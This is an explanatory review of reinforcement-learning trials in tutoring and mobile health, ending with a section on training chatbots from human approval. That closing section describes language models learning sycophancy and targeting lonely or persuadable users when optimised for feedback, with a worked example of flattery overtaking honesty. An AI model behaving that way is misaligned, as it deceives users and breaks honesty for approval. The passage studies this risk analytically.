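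Children who started with 0 to 2 points gained the most with the guide, 2.02 points in the first study and 2.29 in the second. In the second study, they gained significantly more than similar children without the guide, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only seven low scorers in that study had the guide. As with the Kiwi robot's pupils, very low scores would tend to rise somewhat on a second test even without the guide.

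Even a reliable difference between the groups would not show that RL caused it, because children in the control group also had no story, monster or hints. Ruan and colleagues argue that the story was probably not responsible, because in earlier work a version with a story and ordinary hints had done no better than a plain one. A control group whose monster gave random replies would have tested the effect of RL more directly.

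The analysis of the fixed policy also suggests that it adapted to children only to a limited extent. Its choices depended mostly on the child's first test score and anxiety about mathematics, both known before the task began. The number of failed attempts and the tone of the child's messages made almost no difference. The guide gave different kinds of children different mixes of replies, but hardly responded to a child's progress during the task.

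### Adaptive examples in a logic course

A university experiment came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 113 students who used a logic tutor for about five hours as part of a course. The tutor could set an ordinary problem, a guided example with missing reasons for students to fill in at each step, or a "buggy" example with mistakes for them to find and correct. The three groups of students had the same material and differed only in how the type of exercise was chosen.

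For one group, the tutor chose at random. For the second, it still chose at random between problems and examples, but used BKT to pick the type of example. It compared the student's estimated mastery of each logic rule with the average of 721 earlier students, and gave buggy examples to those who were ahead and guided ones to those who were behind. For the third group, a deep RL policy trained on records from 103 earlier students made the choices, using 74 facts about the student.

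| Group | Problems | Buggy examples | Guided examples | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.6% | 33.4% | 27.0% | 65.7 |
| BKT | 43.3% | 31.5% | 25.2% | 72.3 |
| Deep RL | 35.4% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 72.5 |

Both adaptive groups did significantly better than the random group. The BKT result is the more informative of the two because that group had almost the same mix of activities as the random group, so its advantage probably came from matching examples to students. The deep RL group had a very different mix, so its students may have done better because guided examples help most people. Another group with randomly chosen activities, 60% of them guided examples, would have tested this.

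The deep RL policy's preference may also reflect its reward, which was

reward = test score × (1 − time on the current problem)

with time scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a student will score 80 on the tests either way, and a guided example takes 0.2 units of time while a buggy one takes 0.5. The guided example earns 64 and the buggy one 40. To make up the difference, the buggy example would have to raise the test score to 128, on a scale that ends at 100. If finding mistakes takes longer, the policy could learn to avoid buggy examples even when they teach more.

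The test score combined accuracy, solution length and time taken, so speed also affected the results. The BKT group was significantly faster than the random group, at 10.8 minutes per problem against 11.8, but none of the groups differed significantly in how accurately they applied the rules. The adaptive tutors seem to have made students more efficient at logic proofs, but there is less evidence that students made fewer mistakes.

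BKT raised scores most for students who started with little knowledge, and they caught up with their better-prepared classmates. Deep RL produced significantly higher scores among students who started out knowing more. This is surprising because deep RL mostly gave guided examples, which should suit beginners better according to the expertise reversal effect.

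## A five-month trial of an adaptive programming tutor

Most experiments on adaptive tutors have been short, and few have varied only the choice of exercises. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did so in ten Taipei high schools for about five months in 2025. Students learned Python programming from the same recorded lectures and practised on a website with the same chatbot tutor. Only the sequence of practice problems differed.

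The course had ten modules, each with 40 problems at four levels: easy, medium, hard and very hard. An easy problem might be a true-or-false question, while a very hard one might ask for a program that schedules jobs in a factory. Homework usually required 15 problems per module. Students could submit answers as often as they liked, but had to solve each problem before moving on. Half of the students, chosen at random, followed a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Both groups had to complete at least two problems at each of the three higher levels.

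### Reading progress from code

Right and wrong answers reveal little about mastery in a course like this. Every student who moves on has eventually found the right answer, and most fail on the first try, often because of a typo. Bayesian knowledge tracing would estimate from those failed first tries that no student masters the material. The number of submissions is more informative, but some students resubmit after every trivial change.

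Chung and colleagues therefore gave a language model each student's series of submissions and asked it to count only those that made a meaningful change, such as adding a check that an internet address has four parts, rather than adding spaces around a symbol. The number of meaningful submissions explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

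A language model also scored students' conversations with the chatbot from 1 to 10, giving higher scores for asking for explanations than for demanding answers. The paper's main text describes this score as part of the feedback after each problem, but in the supplement's equations it affects only the tutor's initial estimate of how fast a student will learn in a new module.

The team tested that guess on pilot data. Adding the language-model signals raised the software's chance of ranking a random fast learner above a random slow one from 64% to 72%. When the software had to label each case fast or slow, the number it got right rose only from 71 to 73 out of 102.

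The language model reads the code, but a separate model keeps the long-term record of what the student knows. Other research supports this division of labour. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models, unlike knowledge-tracing models, lack a mechanism for following a learner's changing state. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) found that specialised knowledge-tracing models outperform language models, and cites earlier work in which a combination of the two did better than knowledge tracing alone on tutoring conversations. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) describes a system that also combines them. It uses a language model to estimate what the student knows at each turn of a conversation, estimates how hard the tutor's question is, and predicts from both whether the student will answer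 correctly.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that estimates of mastery can be internally consistent but educationally wrong if the list of skills is wrong or too coarse. The Taipei tutor kept a single measure of skill for each module, so it could not represent a student who wrote loops well but could not find mistakes in them. The number of attempts is also an ambiguous sign of skill, because a student who got the chatbot to give them most of a solution would need few attempts and look more skilled than one who tested several ideas of their own.

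### Keeping several guesses about a student

The tutor models a student's skill as the number of meaningful attempts they would need on a standard problem, so a lower number means more skill. Three hidden quantities determine how this number changes during a module: where the student starts, the best level they can reach (their ceiling, which is the lowest number of attempts) and how fast they learn. After each problem,

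new attempts = best level + (old attempts − best level) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

where difficulty runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Suppose a student needs 5 attempts, has a best level of 2 and learns at speed 0.2. An easy problem reduces the 5 to about 4.4, and a very hard one reduces it to about 3.3. The researchers assumed that harder problems teach more. Their equation also leaves out forgetting, although the exam came months after the first modules.

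The tutor can't observe the three quantities, so it keeps many guesses about them, called *particles*, based on the progress of earlier students. Each guess has a weight, the tutor's estimate of the probability that it is right. After every problem, a *particle filter* increases the weight of guesses that predicted the result well and reduces the weight of the others.

Here is one update with invented numbers. The tutor has three guesses, and the student has just needed six meaningful attempts.

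| Guess | Attempts expected | Weight before | Chance of exactly six | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 2 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| Average learner | 4 | 0.30 | 0.104 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Slow learner | 8 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.012 | 0.24 |

The chances come from the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. The filter multiplies each weight by the matching chance, then rescales the products so they add up to one. Six attempts fit the slow learner slightly better than the average one, but the average learner ends up with the largest weight because the slow learner started with a low one.

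### Planning the next problem

The algorithm's reward depends on the difficulty of the problems it chooses, not on learning or exam scores. A problem earns 1 if its difficulty matches the level the researchers' rule prescribes for the student's current skill, and 0.25 less for each level of difference. The rule prescribes easy problems until the student has closed 40% of the gap between their starting point and their best level, medium ones until 60%, hard ones until 80%, and very hard ones after that. This proxy reward reflects the theory that students learn best from problems slightly beyond their current ability.

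In the example, suppose the rule assigns a hard problem to the fast learner, a medium one to the average learner and an easy one to the slow learner. Before the update, the expected reward is 0.875 for a hard problem and 0.825 for a medium one. After the update, these become about 0.73 and 0.90, so the tutor would switch from hard to medium.

The real tutor plans further ahead. For each of the four levels, it simulates 50 sequences of ten problems that start at that level. For each sequence, it picks one guess about the student, with probability proportional to its weight. It chooses the level whose sequences earn the most on average, sets one problem at that level and discards the rest of the plan. After the student solves the problem, the tutor updates the weights and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

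The reward strongly favours hard problems. When the team trained a standard RL algorithm on simulated students with the same reward, it learned to choose the hardest level every time, and the team had to add a penalty for starting too hard. In simulation, the tutor chose an average difficulty of 2.76 for fast learners and 2.68 for slow ones, on the scale from 0 to 3. With perfect knowledge of each student, its rule would have produced averages of 2.80 and 2.27, so the tutor barely distinguished between the two groups and gave slow learners harder problems than the rule prescribed.

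### Exam results

The final exam was a two-hour handwritten paper without digital devices. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, Chung and colleagues analysed 770. They left out 94 who dropped out or missed the exam and 29 whom they flagged for cheating, following rules they had registered in advance. They also left out 154 final-year students, whose course ran faster. Technical delays made the algorithm start a month late for these students, about halfway through their course. The two groups lost almost the same share of students, 26.7% with the fixed order and 26.2% with the adaptive one.

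The adaptive group scored 0.156 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.072, so the data are compatible with a gain anywhere from almost zero to about 0.30. Adjusting for students' backgrounds, schools and year groups changed the estimate only slightly, to 0.150. The adaptive group averaged about 35.5 marks out of 100, and the fixed group about 31.8.

Including the final-year students reduces the gain to 0.116, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. There was a good reason to exclude them, because a late start would weaken any effect, but the main result depends on that decision.

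Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations and students with prior Python skill gained 0.008, but the difference between the two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.066). It makes sense that beginners would gain more, though the trial doesn't firmly establish it.

Students in the adaptive group were also more likely to say they had joined mainly to learn skills for the AI era (43.5%, compared with 32.0% in the fixed group). This difference could easily be due to chance, since the researchers compared many characteristics, and their adjusted estimate accounts for it. All the students had volunteered for a course whose certificate could help them get into university. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that the tutor might not work as well for less motivated students who have fallen behind.

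### Converting the gain into months of schooling

Chung and colleagues write that, by some estimates, the gain equals six to nine months of schooling. They divide the gain of 0.15 standard deviations by the 0.20 to 0.30 that students in high-performing countries such as Finland learn in a year, which gives half to three-quarters of a year. That is six to nine months if a school year counts as twelve months, but about four and a half to seven if it counts as nine.

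The method comes from *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), which compared the reading skills of adults with different amounts of education in five low- and middle-income countries and estimated that a year of school adds 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations of literacy. The estimate wasn't based on Python skills or Taiwanese teenagers. An ordinary school year teaches no Python to a student who isn't taking the subject, and dividing a gain by an amount close to zero can produce almost any number of years.

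RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) gives an extreme example from eleventh-grade reading, in which one method converted a negative effect into 37 years of learning and another converted it into minus 276. The commentary recommends using percentiles instead. The Taipei gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

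Angel Chung, a co-author, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and Hamsa Bastani, another co-author, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* that the gain was hard to convert precisely into months. The result is still respectable. Kraft (2020) argues in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* that effects that look small by the usual statistical standards are large compared with those of most programmes tested in real schools.

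### Whether engagement caused the gain

Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group made more attempts and spent about three minutes longer on each problem. According to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the fixed group. Bastani describes the gains as essentially free because teaching time and teachers' workload did not increase, but the students practised for about twice as long. The trial therefore doesn't show that adaptive practice teaches more per hour.

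Chung and colleagues conclude that greater engagement produced the gain. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the adaptive sequence into a part that occurs through engagement and a part that doesn't. The effect through time spent was about 0.19 standard deviations, and a separate analysis found an effect through attempts of about 0.15. In both analyses, the remaining effect was close to zero.

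The researchers assigned students to sequences at random, so the adaptive sequence probably caused the extra time and attempts. But they did not randomly assign how hard students worked. Students who enjoy programming may practise longer and also do better in exams for other reasons, which would make practice look more effective than it is. Chung and colleagues calculate that the indirect effect would disappear if unmeasured influences on engagement and on exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3. They consider the result robust to moderate confounding, but a correlation that high seems quite possible when the only measure of motivation was one multiple-choice question.

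Time and attempts are also questionable measures of engagement, because harder problems require more of both. The tutor's model predicts that the same student will need four times as many attempts on a very hard problem as on an easy one. The adaptive group got somewhat harder problems on average, so its students may have worked longer because they had to, not because the problems interested them. The tutor also treats more attempts as a sign of low skill, whereas the mediation analysis treats them as a sign of engagement.

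To test whether harder problems alone could explain the gain, the researchers used data from 28 pilot students who had received problems of random difficulty. Students whose problems were one level harder on average scored 0.42 standard deviations higher, but with a standard error of 0.36, the difference was not significant. This result can't rule out difficulty as the explanation, because the estimate is almost three times the gain in the main trial. In the pilot, though, hard problems seemed to help mainly students with prior Python skill, whereas in the main trial the students who gained were beginners. That counts against difficulty as the whole explanation, although 28 students is a very small sample.

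As in the Tega storytelling study, a third group that followed sequences chosen for other students would have shown how much matching the sequence to the student contributed.

### The chatbot and the language-model signals

The trial can't show whether the chatbot helped, because every student had it. Bastani says the team's earlier research found that generative AI can harm learning by making students rely on it too much, so they instructed this chatbot not to give direct answers. They also randomly assigned it one of three teaching styles: guiding students to discover ideas, drilling them with immediate feedback, or acting as a study companion. The styles made no meaningful difference to exam scores. The pilot, with 28 students, compared a chatbot with human tutors, and students with the chatbot did significantly better in one analysis but not in another.

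The trial also doesn't show how much the language-model signals contributed, since no group used the adaptive tutor without them. In simulation, adding them to the starting guess raised the average reward from 0.935 to 0.942, while the fixed sequence earned 0.578. But the simulated students learned exactly as the tutor's equations assume, and the reward measured how well problems matched the researchers' difficulty rule. The simulator also generated the number of meaningful attempts from those equations, so the comparison leaves out any errors the language model makes when it counts attempts in real code.

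## Phone prompts that learn when to encourage exercise

Health researchers have built phone apps that learn whether, when and how to suggest a walk. Users can ignore these suggestions, whereas students in the Taipei course had to solve each problem before moving on. The action is to send a prompt or not, or to choose among several messages. The state includes details such as the person's location and recent activity. The reward is usually the number of steps a wristband or phone counts afterwards.

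Apps that prompt people to exercise have few chances to learn. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that exploration can burden people, and that someone who dislikes the prompts may delete the app.

### Randomising the same person hundreds of times

HeartSteps is an exercise app that university researchers have developed over several trials. In the first, 37 inactive adults used it for 42 days. Five times a day, roughly two and a half hours apart, the app had a fixed 30% chance of sending a suggestion. It sent nothing in some situations, such as when the person was already walking.

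This design is a *micro-randomised trial*, which makes a new random choice at every decision point, here up to 210 times per person, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person to a group once. Researchers can then compare step counts after a prompt with step counts after no prompt, and check whether the difference changes over time. In HeartSteps, suggestions had less and less effect on walking as the study went on, which suggests *habituation*, a weakening response to something repeated. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long version, in which participants wear a tracker for at least ten hours a day while the app keeps randomising its suggestions.

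### Thompson sampling

The next HeartSteps trial replaced the fixed 30% with a learning algorithm, which Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe in *Personalized HeartSteps*. Ninety-one people with mildly raised blood pressure took part. The app still made five decisions a day. The reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the 30 minutes after each decision, so going from 100 steps to 200 counted as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

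The algorithm uses *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. For each person, HeartSteps estimates how much a prompt helps in the current situation and measures how uncertain that estimate is. If there is a 69% chance that a prompt would help, the app sends one with a probability of 69%. The app therefore explores a lot while its estimates are uncertain and less as evidence builds up.

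HeartSteps makes two changes to the standard method. First, it accounts for the possibility that today's prompt may make tomorrow's less effective. It sets the probability of sending a prompt to the probability that the immediate gain exceeds the estimated loss of later activity. Second, it keeps the probability of sending a prompt within limits, which were 20% and 80% in the 91-person trial. The examples in the table are invented and use steps instead of logarithms.

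| Estimated gain from a prompt | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Later cost | Chance that gain exceeds cost | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 40 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 steps | 10 | 0 | 98% | 80% |
| 20 steps | 40 | 30 | 40% | 40% |
| −20 steps | 10 | 0 | 2% | 20% |

To estimate the later downside of sending a suggestion, the app tracks a "dosage" of recent suggestions. At each decision point, it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision point. Each suggestion's contribution therefore halves in 13 or 14 decision points, or a little under three days. The app then uses a simple Markov decision process to estimate how a higher dosage would affect future step counts.

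A plain contextual bandit does not account for the way a prompt can weaken later ones. If a prompt adds 40 steps now but reduces the effect of each of the next ten prompts by 5 steps, the bandit will keep sending prompts that lose 10 steps overall. Liao and colleagues compared their algorithm with a Thompson sampling bandit on 37 simulated users built from the first trial's data. Their algorithm earned a higher total reward for 29 of them.

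### Steps that have nothing to do with the prompt

The reward is noisy because people walk to catch a bus or buy lunch whether or not a phone prompts them, and because a wristband can count hand movements as steps.

Suppose prompts add an average of 50 steps to a person's next half-hour, but the count varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 400. The app prompts at half of its decision points. After 90 days and 450 decisions, the difference between the average step counts with and without a prompt has a standard error of about 38 steps, so the estimated effect could easily be anywhere from −25 to 125. Reducing the standard error to 25 would take nearly seven months of data. If the person is at home half the time, learning with the same precision whether prompts work better there than elsewhere would take four times as long.

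HeartSteps saves time by starting with estimates from the first trial. It also uses its own randomisation to separate the effect of prompts from ordinary walking. If the app had a 30% chance of sending a prompt, it codes a prompt as +0.7 and silence as −0.3. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to zero in every situation, so the estimated effect is still noisy but isn't biased, even if the app's model of ordinary walking is wrong.

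### PEARL: 13,463 Fitbit users

A much larger trial compared several ways of choosing prompts. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, recruited Fitbit users in the United States who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. The team, mostly at Google, randomly assigned 13,463 of them to four groups for 60 days:

- **Control:** no prompts.
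- **Random:** one prompt a day, with its theme and time chosen at random.
- **Survey-based:** one prompt a day, chosen by a fixed rule that favoured the barriers to exercise the person had reported at the start.
- **RL:** one prompt a day, chosen by an algorithm that kept learning.

The three prompted groups received messages from the same set. The messages covered six themes, such as planning and the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which gave 12 possible actions. PEARL used a contextual bandit without Thompson sampling. It chose the action with the highest predicted reward 70% or 80% of the time, and otherwise picked one of the 12 at random. The reward was the change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual pattern before the study.

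The table shows how much more the RL group's daily steps rose than those of each other group.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 (p = 0.0002) | 210 (p = 0.012) |
| Random prompts | 218 (p = 0.005) | 147 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| Survey-based prompts | 238 (p = 0.002) | 135 (adjusted p = 0.195) |

The two adjusted results in month 2 matter most for judging the algorithm, because they were among the trial's four planned main comparisons. Neither was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from 15 fewer steps than the random group to about 310 more, so they don't show that the benefit had disappeared. The comparison with no prompts was significant in both months, but it wasn't one of the four and wasn't adjusted for multiple comparisons.

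The group that received random prompts gained only 78 more steps than the control group in month 1 and 63 more in month 2, and neither difference was significant. The survey-based prompts did no better. Some of these relied on people having pavements or stairs nearby, and users' comments suggested that they often didn't.

The preprint gives two figures for the same participants' average daily steps before the study, 5,618 and about 7,200. The higher figure has a standard deviation of about 3,000, which is impossible if everyone averaged under 8,000, so 5,618 is more plausible. The preprint also gives the share of participants in the analysis as 68%, but 7,711 out of 13,463 is 57%. In the journal version, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report the same numbers of people and the same step gains.

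The first-month gain over the control group was about 5% of the starting 5,618 daily steps, or roughly three minutes of walking a day. The control group also rose to 6,050 steps without any prompts, perhaps because spring was arriving or because people knew they were in a study. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed that increase to the app too.

Leaving out 43% of participants weakens the evidence somewhat. Some were excluded because they had walked too much before the study, which can't bias the comparison. But the analysis also required at least seven days with 500 or more steps in each month, and the prompts may have affected whether people kept wearing the tracker. The analysis included 55% of the control group and 59% of the RL group.

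People's opinions of the prompts were also noisy. In an exit survey that 28% of participants completed, 37% of the RL group gave favourable ratings for how customised and relevant the prompts were, compared with 27% of the random group and 11% of the control group, which had received no prompts.

### Trials with people who have diabetes

A smaller trial, DIAMANTE, reported a larger effect. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. One group received daily texts chosen by Thompson sampling, another received random texts from the same stock, and a control group received only a weekly question about mood. The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps:

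| Group | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 3,197 | 3,803 | 606 (19%) |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 3,757 | 59 (1.6%) |
| Weekly question | 3,480 | 3,616 | 136 (3.9%) |

The RL group's steps rose significantly faster than those of the other groups, but the RL group ended only 46 steps above the random group because it had started about 500 below. The differences at the start were not statistically significant, but some of the gain may be an unusually low group returning to normal. On the first day, the RL group averaged 2,277 steps, against 3,471 in the random group and 3,701 in the control group.

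The RL group also received more texts. Random selection sent no motivational message on 24% of days, compared with 9% for the algorithm. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing better messages from that of sending more of them.

Participants' own phones counted the steps, and the researchers gave no instructions about carrying them. A text could raise the count by getting someone to put the phone in a pocket, even if they walked no more than usual. The RL group was missing an average of 14 days of data per person, compared with 20 in the random group and 26 in the control group, so people in the three groups may have used their phones differently.

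Some of the same researchers later tested mental health texts on 1,121 adults. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm was designed to choose texts that would raise people's daily mood ratings. Depression symptoms fell by 25% on average across the trial, but the decrease did not differ significantly between people who received texts chosen by the algorithm, people who received random texts and people who only rated their mood.

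For medication, the reward can be closer to the behaviour that matters. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the REINFORCE trial, in which 60 people with type 2 diabetes received electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For six months, an algorithm sent daily texts to 29 of them and selected, for example, whether to stress the benefits of taking the pills or the dangers of missing them, and whether to mention loved ones. The reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the person had taken.

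People who received the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.6 percentage points (p = 0.047). The raw difference was about half that, 6.6 points, and could easily be due to chance in groups this small, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The control group received no motivational texts, so the trial can't show whether personalised texts work better than ordinary reminders. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing the two.

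### Whether these systems personalise at all

An algorithm can help people without learning anything about them as individuals. Compared with random selection, PEARL's algorithm sent more prompts about people's ability to exercise and more prompts in the afternoon. If such prompts work better for nearly everyone, a fixed rule favouring them might have done just as well. In an exploratory analysis of REINFORCE, 16 of the 29 people who received texts took their pills equally well after every type of message, which would leave little to personalise for them.

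Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, looked for evidence of personalisation in the 91-person HeartSteps trial. For some users, the app's forecasts favoured prompting on almost every day of the study. This could mean that prompts suited those users, but the pattern can also arise by chance. Each forecast uses all the data so far, so a few coincidental walks after early prompts can affect the forecasts for weeks.

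The researchers therefore tested how often the algorithm would produce such patterns if prompts had no effect:

1. They scored each user by the share of days on which the forecast favoured prompting, and counted a user as striking if this was at least 90% or at most 10%.
2. They fitted a model to each user's data, then set the effect of prompts to zero. They kept the user's real situations, such as location, and the ups and downs in steps that the model couldn't explain.
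3. They ran the HeartSteps algorithm from the beginning on these simulated users, with new random decisions each time, and repeated this 500 times.
4. They compared the patterns in the real trial with those in the reruns.

The trial had 18 striking users out of the 63 with enough data. About 20% of the reruns produced a more extreme count, so the total by itself is weak evidence that the app had learned anything. The direction of the patterns is more informative. For 17 of the 18, the forecasts consistently favoured prompting, and no rerun produced that many such users. The other user's forecasts consistently favoured silence, and every rerun had more than one such user.

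The researchers compared each user's score with the scores of simulated versions of that user. Thirteen of the 18 users had patterns that rarely or never appeared in the simulations. The other five users' patterns could have arisen by chance.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether the app had learned when to prompt. This time they removed only the influence of one feature of the situation on the prompt's estimated effect, and left the rest of that effect in place.

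| Feature | Users with a striking pattern | Compared with the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| How much steps at that time of day had varied over the past week | 39 of 60 | More than in any rerun |
| At home or work, or elsewhere | 7 of 12 | More than in any rerun |
| How much the person used the app | 4 of 43 | Fewer than in the reruns |

For most users who showed a pattern, the app predicted that prompts would help more when their step counts at that time of day had been steady, and when they were at home or work. The team had also expected app use to matter, but the test did not support this.

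These results are good evidence that the app learned something real about prompts, but weaker evidence that it treated people differently because they respond differently. The first test simulated users for whom prompts did nothing, so the trial results could exceed the simulated ones even if prompts helped everyone by the same amount. The patterns for location and steadiness also ran mostly in one direction, so a single rule for everyone might capture much of what the app learned. To test for differences between people, the researchers could simulate users who all share the same non-zero effect and see whether the real users vary more than the simulated ones.

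The test also checks only the app's forecasts, so it can't show that users walked more than they would have with a fixed schedule.

### Habituation, burden and drop-out

Prompts can lose their effect before an app learns to send fewer of them. Liao and colleagues describe a user in the HeartSteps pilot who took 231 more steps per half-hour after the app began sending suggestions than in the week before. The app then sent the user many suggestions, and the estimated effect of these suggestions began to fall around 10 July. The dosage adjustment had lowered the probability of sending one somewhat, but not enough, and that probability didn't really start to fall until 16 July.

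Another pilot user walked slightly less once the suggestions began. The app's estimate of the suggestions' benefit fell below zero, but it kept sending them with a probability of 20% to 40%. Liao and colleagues considered this too high and began revising the algorithm.

The lower limit on the probability makes this problem hard to avoid. The limit ensures that the app keeps trying prompts in case the person's response changes, and it gives researchers data they can analyse. But with five decisions a day, a 20% minimum means that someone who is always available gets an average of at least one prompt a day, or 90 over a 90-day study. This holds even if the app's estimate of the chance that prompts help is close to zero. Liao and colleagues' original design had a minimum of 10%, which would halve that number.

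All 12 of PEARL's possible actions were prompts, so its algorithm couldn't respond to habituation by sending nothing. PEARL's advantage over no prompts was smaller in the second month, possibly because of habituation. But in an analysis of daily steps over the whole study, the decline in that advantage could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.696).

Extra messages may also make people less willing to respond to the ones the system learns from. In the mental health trial, the control group answered the daily mood question more often than the groups that also received advice. Those answers were the algorithm's reward, so sending more advice could have left it with less data to learn from.

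*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a reanalysis of the first HeartSteps trial, excluded 10 of the 37 users because they had no interactions with the app. In PEARL, 11.3% of all participants and 13.5% of the control group withdrew. Lee and colleagues suspect that some of the control group left because they realised they wouldn't get any prompts, so drop-out doesn't always mean that prompts are a burden.

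If an algorithm learns only from recorded steps, drop-out can hide the harm its prompts do. Suppose prompts add 50 steps for nine people out of ten and annoy the tenth so much that they delete the app. That person's data stops, so the recorded benefit is still 50 steps, and the algorithm does not learn to send fewer prompts to similar people.

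## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot developers rarely find out whether an answer helped anyone, whereas an exercise app can at least count steps. They therefore train chatbots largely on people's opinions of the answers. These opinions come from paid raters, who follow written instructions, and from ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, often while talking about their own lives.

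### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns opinions about whole replies into a reward. In its standard form it has three steps:

1. The language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second neural network that gives any reply a score.
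3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, A's chance is 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each answer gets a single score for everyone, so if people choose A 73% of the time, the scores are the same whether everyone leans slightly towards A or about three-quarters of people strongly want it.

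A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those people have judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the language model moves far from its starting point:

adjusted reward = r(y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives reply y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a reply has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about 0.23. The policy with the highest average score after the penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(y)/β). The starting model therefore acts like the default interface in X2T, because a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its score.

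### Paid raters and ordinary users

Learning from users' ratings requires a different reward model, because a user typically rates one reply without seeing an alternative. Developers can train this reward model to predict whether a reply will get a positive reaction. Such reactions are rare. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

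A chatbot also has more information about its users than about paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it. Training can therefore exploit only weaknesses that raters share, not those of one particular rater. But a user's messages may reveal that they are lonely or easily persuaded.

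Paid crowdworkers and users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, both somewhat favour agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable replies were in existing collections of human choices. Crowdworkers chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. For Chatbot Arena users, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%.

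Agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right. *Sycophancy* is agreement or flattery that the facts don't warrant. When someone made an invalid moral claim, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points among Arena users but only 3.4 among the crowdworkers. The two groups judged different conversations, so the kind of rater may not explain the whole difference.

### When flattery wins

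Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.60 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.75. (These numbers are invented.) If approval carries a share w of the weight and quality carries the rest, the rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.60w = 0.8 − 0.20w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.75w = 0.5 + 0.25w

They are equal when w is two-thirds, and above that the flattering reply scores higher. The last column of the table is for a starting model that was equally likely to give either reply, with β set to 0.1.

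| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 32% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 82% |

Flattering replies become much more common well before the weight at which they win. That weight also depends on how much people enjoy flattery. If the flattering reply scored 0.90 for approval, it would win at any weight above one half.

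A trial that counted thumbs-up presses would miss the problem. It would show approval rising from 0.60 towards 0.75, and the developers would think they had improved the chatbot.

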